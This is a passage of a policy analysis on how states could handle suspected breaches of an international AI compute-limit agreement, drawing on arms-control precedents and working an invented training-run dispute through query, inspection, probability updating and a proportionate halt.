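By default, each party decides for itself whether the agreement has been broken. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty if another party has committed a material breach, but it does not require the state to convince anyone first. States also tend to judge their own compliance generously. During the Reagan administration, a Pentagon legal unit checked each missile-defence test against secret internal rules and concluded that the tests complied with the ABM Treaty. Some of the rules depended on design limits that outsiders could not observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

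Allies may not believe the accuser either. Roberts writes that the yellow rain charges led many friends of the United States to doubt that it could get its evidence right. He writes that the 1998 American attack on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which Washington linked to chemical weapons, added to those doubts. He adds that a government may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join a penalty.

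A political council can spread responsibility for a judgement, though it may take years. In April 2020, investigators from the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and in April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia opposed the suspension but had no veto. The penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks, but it was based on a published technical finding.

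Expert panels are better suited to questions such as how many chips ran and for how long. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its panels unusual power in 1995. Members must accept a panel's report unless all of them agree to reject it, which the winner is unlikely to do. The same rule applies to retaliation against a state that ignores the report. The appeals body proved to be the weak point. The United States blocked appointments to it until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing. Even without an appeal, a panel could take up to 18 months, according to Downs and colleagues.

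The International Court of Justice can settle what a disputed phrase means only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Simmons notes that the court decided on average only one contested case a year during the Cold War.

An AI agreement could divide the work of handling an allegation among several bodies. Technical experts from both sides would report on the facts and write separate opinions where they disagreed. A council would order short, reversible measures based on that report, and a court or arbitrator could interpret the agreement's wording for future cases. Governments will keep the most severe decisions for themselves regardless of the agreement's terms.

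### Article XI of the November 2025 draft

The AI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has a dispute procedure in three clauses, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The first clause lets any party raise a concern, including about an ambiguous situation. The accuser notifies the accused, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, and Scher and colleagues halved this because AI moves quickly. They accept that even five days may be too long, and a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could finish a training run at the draft's ceiling in less than that. The draft sets no penalty for a late or evasive answer.

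If the answer doesn't resolve the issue, the second clause lets the accuser ask the council to help clarify and adjudicate. The council can share information, ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical meetings and recommend a solution. It can also approve a challenge inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. But both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so they would need to have agreed on lists of names beforehand. This clause has no deadlines. The chemical convention at least lets an accuser request a special session of all its members if the doubt remains after 60 days.

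If the council "determines there was a violation", it may, under the third clause, require extra monitoring or restrictions, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend forcible action. The clause does not specify how sure the council must be. Under the chemical convention, the full membership decides on penalties and can refer grave cases to the United Nations. The draft gives more of this power to the council.

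The main gap is that Article XI provides no measures between helping with an inquiry and finding a violation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly fills this gap in other articles. It would let an international agency order a pause in a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities. It would also require operators to switch off hardware if the agency could not verify that it was free of prohibited work. Because neither step requires a finding that anyone broke the rules, these are the most useful provisions in either draft for an ambiguous case.

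### Protective actions

Article XII of the November 2025 draft goes much further. If there is "credible evidence" that a state is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, force is a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has ended. Other parties may not treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

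Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that spelling out the conditions strengthens deterrence and helps prevent misuse. The publication duty is a sensible safeguard, but the attacking state judges the evidence for itself, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The related draft adds to the risk by presuming that unauthorised AI work above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, even if an engineer's mistake pushed a run over the ceiling.

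The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, State Department lawyers advised that even Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba did not amount to an armed attack. Chayes and Chayes think this advice helped lead President Kennedy to choose a naval quarantine, approved by the Organization of American States, over an air strike. Abram Chayes was the department's chief lawyer at the time, so he was not a neutral witness.

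The Iraq war shows the harm that acting on a mistaken belief can do. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted more time. American teams that searched the country after the invasion found none either.

### When the accused is a great power

The draft's Executive Council has two members, the United States and China, and both must consent to a challenge inspection. Either could block an inspection of itself. It could also block a finding against itself, because a majority of two requires both votes. Article XI would therefore work reasonably well against a smaller state, but hardly at all in the most important case, a dispute between the United States and China.

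The related draft proposes a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and decides most questions by majority. Eight votes could therefore authorise an inspection in China or the United States, though it is unclear whether either country would sign such a text.

A more promising option is to reverse the default, so that a measure takes effect unless the council votes to stop it, as with WTO rulings. But in a council of two, this would let the accuser impose the measure alone, so it is safe only for measures that are short, easy to undo and not very burdensome. An automatic two-week pause might qualify, but sanctions would not.

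Using force against a nuclear power would risk nuclear war, and no review clause can reduce that risk. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the other long proposal for an AI agreement, would place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's if the agreement failed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that during a false alarm, a state could be tempted to strike or seize these vulnerable data centres first. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on forces that can survive a first strike, such as submarines, but data centres within easy reach of the other side would lack that protection.

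### Matching the response to the doubt

A government can justify a cheap response on weaker evidence than an expensive one. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *H* the harm a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response if it is innocent. On average, responding does more good than harm if:

*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

The table sets *H* at 100 for every response. The costs are invented, and their order matters more than their size.

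| Response | Main cost if the accused was innocent | Illustrative cost | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Staff time; some exposure of secrets | 1 | 1% |
| Temporary halt to the disputed work | Idle chips and delayed projects | 5 | 5% |
| Proportionate suspension | Both sides lose benefits; the accused may reply in kind | 30 | 23% |
| Sanctions | Damage to companies and the public; slow to lift | 100 | 50% |
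| Withdrawal | Limits end because of a mistake | 400 | 80% |
| Attack on a data centre | Deaths and possible war | 900 | 90% |

In the earlier example of a detector with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, one alarm meant a 27 per cent probability of guilt, and a second, independent alarm raised it to 87 per cent. On these figures, one alarm would justify a halt and perhaps a limited suspension, and two would justify sanctions but not an attack. The assumption of equal harm is crude, since monitoring alone does not stop a violation and a halt only gains time. But officials who disagree with the numbers can say which one they think is wrong.

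Additional monitoring, such as extra meters or more frequent visits, gives an honest state a way to clear itself. Article XI lists it among the penalties for a violation, so accepting it looks like a confession. It would be better to offer it before any finding, for a fixed period, with a written statement that it implies no guilt.

**A temporary halt.** At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, a data centre with 10,000 of them holds about $310 million worth of chips. If they last four years, a two-week halt that leaves all of them idle wastes about $3 million, before counting lost business. That is a small amount to a government worried about a dangerous model. The halt should cover only the disputed job, so that hospitals and other customers keep their service, and it should end automatically unless the council extends it. A rival could still use repeated halts to slow down a competitor.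 To discourage this, the accuser could pay the operator's costs whenever the records cleared the accused.

### Suspension and the end of New START

In January 2023 the United States found that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and a meeting of the treaty's consultative body. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the numerical limits. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that Russia in turn alleged American non-compliance. One old complaint was that the United States had removed some bombers and submarine launch tubes from the count by converting them in ways Russia could not confirm.

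The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in steps. From March it withheld its regular data on nuclear forces. In June it stopped most notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, stopped sharing missile-test data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It still kept to the limits and offered to reverse all these measures if Russia returned to compliance.

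The American reply was proportionate, and neither side used the dispute as a reason to build quickly beyond the limits. But both governments had suspended the exchange of information, which they most needed to settle their doubts. If Russia was in fact within every limit, the suspension made that even harder for the United States to confirm.

New START would have expired on 5 February 2026 even without the dispute, because the parties had already used the one extension it allowed. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty lapsed without an agreement to do so. The parties to an AI agreement could suspend other benefits, such as chip deliveries or joint research, and keep monitoring in place until the agreement ended.

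### Sanctions and the Iran deal's clock

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States, China and Russia, set a deadline for each stage of a dispute. A complaint went to a joint commission for 15 days and then to foreign ministers for another 15. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion, and the commission then had five more days to consider it. If the complaining state still saw "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out its own commitments or notify the UN Security Council.

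The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping UN sanctions on Iran lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned. A veto, which normally blocks sanctions, would therefore bring them back. The whole process could take as little as 65 days.

The deal first broke down outside this procedure. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the nuclear limits. Trump objected mainly to what the deal allowed. Punishing a state while it complies gives it less reason to continue, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits one by one. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal permitted 3.67 per cent.

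Britain, France and Germany began the dispute process in January 2020, but the parties extended its first stage. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The three European countries notified the Security Council on 28 August. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the 15 votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China declared their return invalid, arguing among other things that the Europeans had not properly completed the earlier stages.

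The automatic return of sanctions overcame the opposition of two permanent members. But the parties disputed whether the time limits had been counted correctly, and a five-year delay had greatly weakened the threat. An AI agreement with a similar procedure would need an official record of when each stage began and ended, a limit on extensions, and much shorter deadlines.

### Walking away from SALT II

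The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II informally, because the United States never ratified it. In June 1985 President Reagan said the United States would continue to do so, but reserved the right to respond proportionately to Soviet violations. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the treaty's limits would no longer govern American decisions. Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, count unresolved compliance problems among the causes of this decision. In November 1986 the United States exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

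The United States gave up the whole set of limits partly because of the SS-25 allegation, which was still in dispute and which it had not proved. The immediate damage was small. The Soviet Union said it would keep observing the limits for the time being, and negotiations towards START continued. One reason is that SALT II's limits were loose. According to Downs and colleagues, they allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on the SALT talks, thought the argument over violations was full of trivia and distracted from the real question, the state of American forces.

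Leaving a strict AI limit would be more dangerous because it would free states and companies to do things they badly wanted to do. A developer with idle chips and a finished design could start a much larger training run on the day the limit ended.

### How much notice to give before leaving

Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party makes that judgement itself, but it must give notice before leaving. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention set the notice period at three months, and the ABM Treaty and START set it at six. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

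Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. He argues that if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and began building a data centre for them, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep members bound by the agreement while the outsider caught up. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

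Under the November 2025 draft, withdrawal would take 12 months. In that time, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. It would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues want to keep withdrawal from becoming a route to superintelligence. But a state leaving because it fears a rival is unlikely to disable its chips first. Finke argues that giving states too little freedom in an agreement makes violations more likely, and the draft's withdrawal terms seem likely to have that effect.

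Four months is the better notice period for the case he describes. It does not help a party that suspects another member of cheating now, since a forbidden run could finish long before the notice expired. That party needs a right to suspend particular duties quickly, which would also make it less likely to leave in haste. The remaining members also cannot judge how quickly a departing state could act from the time it takes to build a data centre, because that state may already have the chips. The limits and inspections should therefore continue throughout the notice period.

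A state that takes back its notice of withdrawal should also have to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

### Trusting the referees

Friedman argues that even with good monitoring, the parties to an AI agreement would have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring devices, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He is responding to supporters of such agreements, who sometimes suggest that good monitoring would remove the need for trust. He adds that monitoring can help to establish whether a state broke a rule but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as power shifts.

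He is right that no system can do without trust. His own alternative, which starts with narrow duties and reversible concessions, includes third-party dispute resolution, and the parties would have to trust the third party too. But an agreement can reduce how much depends on any one judgement. Each side can appoint half the experts and publish its own opinion. While doubt remains, the body's orders can be short and cheap to obey, so that a wrong decision might cost millions of dollars but would not end the agreement. The parties can also fix the tests and margins of error in advance, as was done for the neutron readings of 1989.

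The parties could also test the dispute body before they needed it. Each party would submit invented cases, some with a hidden violation and some without, and the body's experts would decide them using the kind of incomplete records they would see in practice. The results would show how often the body found a violation where there was none and how often it missed a real one. They would be less informative about how its members would behave when their own government was accused.

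## A suspected training run taken through the whole procedure

A government that waits for a dispute procedure to finish may be giving a cheating rival time to get ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of this delay with a model of two countries that have both paused advanced AI development. One country, the follower, is six months behind the other and may secretly resume work.

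### What a month of delay costs

If the follower resumes in secret at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is the leader's response window, *w*. Monitoring produces findings at random moments, at an average rate of *m* per month, so the probability that the leader catches the secret advance in time is:

1 − e^(−*mw*)

A follower that the leader catches in time ends up in an open race, and one that escapes gains a decisive lead. Gan gives the race a value of 1.0, continued cooperation 2.5 and a successful secret advance 3.2. Cheating does not pay as long as:

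*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*

Here *ξ*, the Greek letter xi, measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of what a successful cheat gains over a race, divided by what cooperation gains over a race:

*ξ* = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that minimum, the leader would catch only about 32 per cent of secret advances in time. In the model this is just enough to deter the follower, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in Gan's example.

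The window also shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that resumed after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. That point comes at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to respond to a finding, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

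A slow dispute procedure has the same effect, because the follower keeps training while the governments argue. In this example, each month of procedure shortens the agreement by about four months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates matter less than the direction of the effect. Closer rivals would have even less time. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

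Gan assumes that every finding is true. When the leader receives a finding, it restarts its own programme and the pause ends. Doing this after a false alarm would destroy an agreement that both countries had kept. Taking time to check the finding could prevent that, a benefit the model leaves out. Nobody in the model can stop the suspected work during an inquiry either, though doing so would make up for some of the time the inquiry takes.

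### An invented case

This case is invented. State A and State B have agreed to limit each model to 10^26 FLOP. A developer in State A declares a 100-day run, starting on 1 March, on 30,000 chips equivalent to H100s. It expects a utilisation of 35 per cent and a total of 0.91 × 10^26 FLOP. State B's analysts think that utilisation is closer to 40 per cent, which gives the earlier estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. On 24 April, after 55 days, their detector raises an alarm. With the error rates used before, there is a 27 per cent chance of a violation, meaning that the model's total has passed the limit or will pass it before the run ends on 8 June.

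State B first works out how long it has. Inspectors have already counted the chips, so the main doubt is about utilisation, which could plausibly be as high as 50 per cent. At that rate the run would reach the limit after:

10^26 / (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.50 × 86,400) ≈ 77 days

That is 17 May. At 40 per cent utilisation the date would be 5 June. The procedure should finish before the earlier date, which leaves about three weeks:

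| Step | Deadline | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 24 hours after the alarm | 25 April | A question commits State B to little, so it needs no long internal review |
| Evidence preservation | The day of the query | 25 April | Operators routinely delete logs and old copies of models |
| Data request | First answer in 48 hours, records in four days | 27 and 29 April | The developer should already hold the records and only has to copy and sign them |
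| Technical session | Two days after the records | 1 May | Specialists need time to read the records |
| Managed access | Request the next day, entry within 24 hours, at most 84 hours on site | 3 to 6 May | A longer wait would give a violator time to invent consistent records |
| Finding | Draft in two days, 48 hours for comments, one day to finish | 11 May | State A can correct mistakes and mark trade secrets |
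| Response | Two days after the finding | 13 May | Any halt can start on 14 May, three days before the earliest crossing |

The whole procedure takes 19 days. At the rate in Gan's example, that would still shorten the agreement by about two and a half months.

These deadlines are shorter than those suggested earlier, which allowed a week for a first answer and another week for records, because the cluster is much larger. Some of them have precedents. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) requires a state to answer another's request for clarification within 48 hours, and gives an inspected state 48 hours to comment on the draft report. The 84 hours on site come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

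Either treaty's full timetable would be too slow here. The test-ban treaty lets inspectors stay for 60 days and ask for 70 more, which is longer than the training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows ten days for a clarification. If the host contests the perimeter, an inspection can end as late as 192 hours after the team's arrival, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. The final report can take another 30 days. If a query were sent on 25 April, the final report could therefore arrive in the second week of June, after the run had finished.

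Scher and colleagues give a further reason for setting deadlines in hours and days. They hope parties will then wait for a ruling before taking their own protective actions.

The query needs a channel staffed on both sides. Public statements do not specify who would staff the American-Chinese incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a way for each side to send prompt warnings about its own models. Using it to ask about the other side's models would be different and more awkward.

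Officials should also rehearse this stage, because in most disputes the query and the answer will probably matter more than the inspection. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) notes that the test-ban organisation has held exercises for on-site inspections, while the treaty's procedure for consultation and clarification has received far less attention.

Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers can check declared uses and search for hidden clusters at the same time, so State B's satellite analysts can look for undeclared data centres while its engineers read the logs. During managed access, both sides also need to monitor what leaves the site. Because a model can be transferred over a network, the host would have to start logging outgoing traffic on the day of the query.

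### Updating the probability

Of the 67 alarms in the earlier example, 18 came from violations and 49 from lawful runs. The odds of a violation are therefore 18 to 49, or about 0.367. To account for new evidence, State B multiplies these odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if there was a violation, divided by the probability of seeing it if the run was lawful.

Suppose that on 29 April the developer supplies complete logs with valid digital signatures, and that such logs are five times likelier if it complied:

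0.367 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.073

0.073 / (1 + 0.073) ≈ 0.07

The chance of a violation falls from 27 per cent to about 7. Now suppose instead that the logs are missing, which is three times likelier if the developer cheated:

0.367 × 3 ≈ 1.10

1.10 / (1 + 1.10) ≈ 0.52

The chance rises to about 52 per cent. Missing logs are not proof, because honest companies lose data too.

The two ratios are invented but consistent with each other, since both hold if about 71 per cent of compliant developers and only 14 per cent of violators could produce complete signed logs. A strict rule on keeping records is useful even before any dispute. If 95 per cent of compliant developers could produce their logs, missing logs would be about 17 times likelier under a violation than under compliance, and would raise the probability of a violation to 86 per cent. The parties could estimate the real ratios from drills in which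 some teams try to forge logs. The logs would also have to be independent of the power readings that set off the alarm.

### Cleared

In the first ending, the signed logs show a utilisation of 35 per cent, as the developer declared. State B now puts the chance of a violation at 7 per cent. That is still slightly above the 5 per cent threshold for a halt, based on the illustrative figures given earlier, so State B asks for one more check. Under managed access, a secured computer repeats 60 random segments of the run, and all match the saved copies. If that result is ten times more likely under compliance than under a violation, the probability of a violation drops to about 0.7 per cent, and State B closes the case.

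The developer never had to stop. Under the earlier figures, one alarm was enough to justify a halt, but a halt on 25 April would have achieved little because the declared chips could not reach the limit before 17 May.

State B should not be penalised for asking. The test-ban treaty penalises only frivolous or abusive inspection requests. Its council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. A query based on a published error model would be neither. State B should, however, correct its assumption about utilisation. If it keeps assuming 40 per cent for a developer that achieves 35, it will raise the same false alarm at the next large run.

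### An honest overrun

In the second ending, the developer's engineers find a mistake while assembling the records. The software that counts their computation left out a second data centre, which had used 0.50 × 10^26 FLOP to generate training data for the model. The run itself had used 0.54 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 29 April, so the total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. State A reports this the same day.

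The developer has broken the limit. The tolerance band does not apply, because it covers outside estimates and this figure comes from the developer's own records. State B was right to suspect a breach but wrong about the cause, since utilisation was only 35 per cent, as declared. If State B had asked only about the 30,000 chips, the records would have satisfied it. A data request should therefore cover everything that counts towards the model's total.

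It is harder to establish whether the mistake was honest. It helps that the developer reported it unprompted, though a developer that expected to be caught might do the same. Better evidence is that the faulty software had also undercounted two small runs that were nowhere near the limit, so the developer had nothing to gain. The code's history also shows that an engineer introduced the fault eight months earlier, before anyone had planned the disputed run.

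The same remedy applies whether or not the developer meant to exceed the limit. The run went over by about five days of training. The developer stops the run, goes back to the copy it saved at the end of 24 April, when the total was just under the limit, and deletes all later copies. Inspectors check the digital fingerprints of the remaining copies. The developer also recalculates the totals for its other recent runs. Intent matters for any further measures, such as a fine under State A's law or more frequent visits.

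### Unresolved

In the third ending, the signed logs for 1 March to 25 April are gone. The developer blames a storage failure. It has kept complete records since the query, and these show 35 per cent utilisation. Too few saved copies survive from the earlier weeks for inspectors to repeat that part of the run. The developer has broken the record-keeping rule, but nobody can show whether it did so to hide something, and the probability stays at 52 per cent.

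If the chips ran at 50 per cent until the query and at 35 per cent afterwards, the total on the evening of 13 May is:

(56 × 1.296 + 18 × 0.907) × 10^24 ≈ 0.89 × 10^26

The numbers 1.296 and 0.907 are the daily totals at the two rates. The council now has to choose between halting the run for two weeks and letting it continue under added monitoring. Either choice could be a mistake:

| | If the developer complied | If the developer cheated |
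|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt | Idle chips worth about $9 million, and a delayed project | The run stops before the declared chips take it past the limit, and inspectors gain two weeks |
| Continue under added monitoring | The cost of meters and visits, and some exposure of secrets | The run passes the limit around 26 May and ends about 12 per cent over it, or further if undeclared chips contributed |

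The $9 million is three times the earlier figure for idling 10,000 chips. In 100 disputes like this one, a policy of halting would delay 48 honest developers and stop 52 violators. A policy of continuing would spare the 48 and let the 52 carry on. Halting does more good than harm if the harm that it averts in each violation is worth more than:

(0.48 / 0.52) × $9 million ≈ $8 million

If lost business made a halt ten times as expensive, the figure would be about $83 million. With signed logs and a probability of 7 per cent, it would be about $120 million even without the lost business.

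A halt is the better choice here. Governments that had agreed to such a limit would presumably value preventing a breach at far more than $8 million. Undeclared chips could also have contributed during the missing weeks, and a meter installed in May cannot rule that out. If inspectors had ruled it out by other means, the council could reasonably let the run continue until about 25 May, since the declared chips could not take it past the limit before then.

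Research also suggests that a halt is easier to supervise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a passive power meter outside the chips could detect hidden training in a data centre whose operator claimed to be running only finished models. Over a long run, its test caught most attempts at concealment within a day. The best evasion method remained undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. During a halt, the chips could therefore be used to answer customers' questions while a meter checked for training, which would reduce the $9 million loss. The meter would be less useful if the run continued, because everyone would expect to see training.

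Inspectors would need to test the monitor first. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that had deteriorated until it could barely detect training. It raised no more alarms on declared work than a working monitor, so the lack of alarms looked reassuring. A single control run, in which the operator openly trains a model and inspectors check whether the monitor detects it, was enough to expose the fault.

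At 52 per cent, the illustrative costs given earlier would also justify sanctions, but by too narrow a margin to act on. An official who had put the chance of a violation at 1 per cent instead of 2 before the alarm would now put it at 35 per cent.

The halt ends after 27 May unless the council extends it. If nothing new has been found, the council could let the run resume but count the undocumented weeks as if training had continued at the fastest plausible rate. The developer could then train for 12 more days instead of the 26 it had planned. An honest developer would lose two weeks of training because it kept poor records, and a dishonest one would gain nothing by having deleted the logs of its declared chips. The two governments would publish separate opinions on what happened in March and April.

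### A checklist for officials

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council that reviews an inspection report must consider whether anyone broke the rules, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An official reviewing an AI dispute could ask more detailed questions. A "no" to any of them shows that someone departed from the procedure, which is different from violating the training limit.

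1. Did the accuser send a private query within 24 hours of the alarm, naming the data centre, the dates, the suspected total and the rule?
2. Did the accuser write down its starting probability, and how much weight it would give to each possible answer, before it saw the records?
3. Did the operator stop deleting records on the day of the query, at every site that contributed to the model?
4. Did the accused answer within 48 hours and supply records for the model's whole total within four days?
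5. Did specialists from both sides attend the technical session and list the points on which they still disagreed?
6. Did inspectors enter within 24 hours of the request, and did someone log the network traffic leaving the site until they arrived?
7. Where the host restricted access, did it offer another way to answer the question, and did the inspectors record whether that was good enough?
8. Did the inspectors test each monitor with a training job that they knew about?
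9. Did the accused have 48 hours to comment on the draft finding?
10. Does the finding treat the size of the run, the meaning of the rule and the developer's intent as separate questions?
11. Did the response take effect before the earliest date on which the run could have passed the limit, and does it have an end date?
12. Did both governments agree in writing to every extension?
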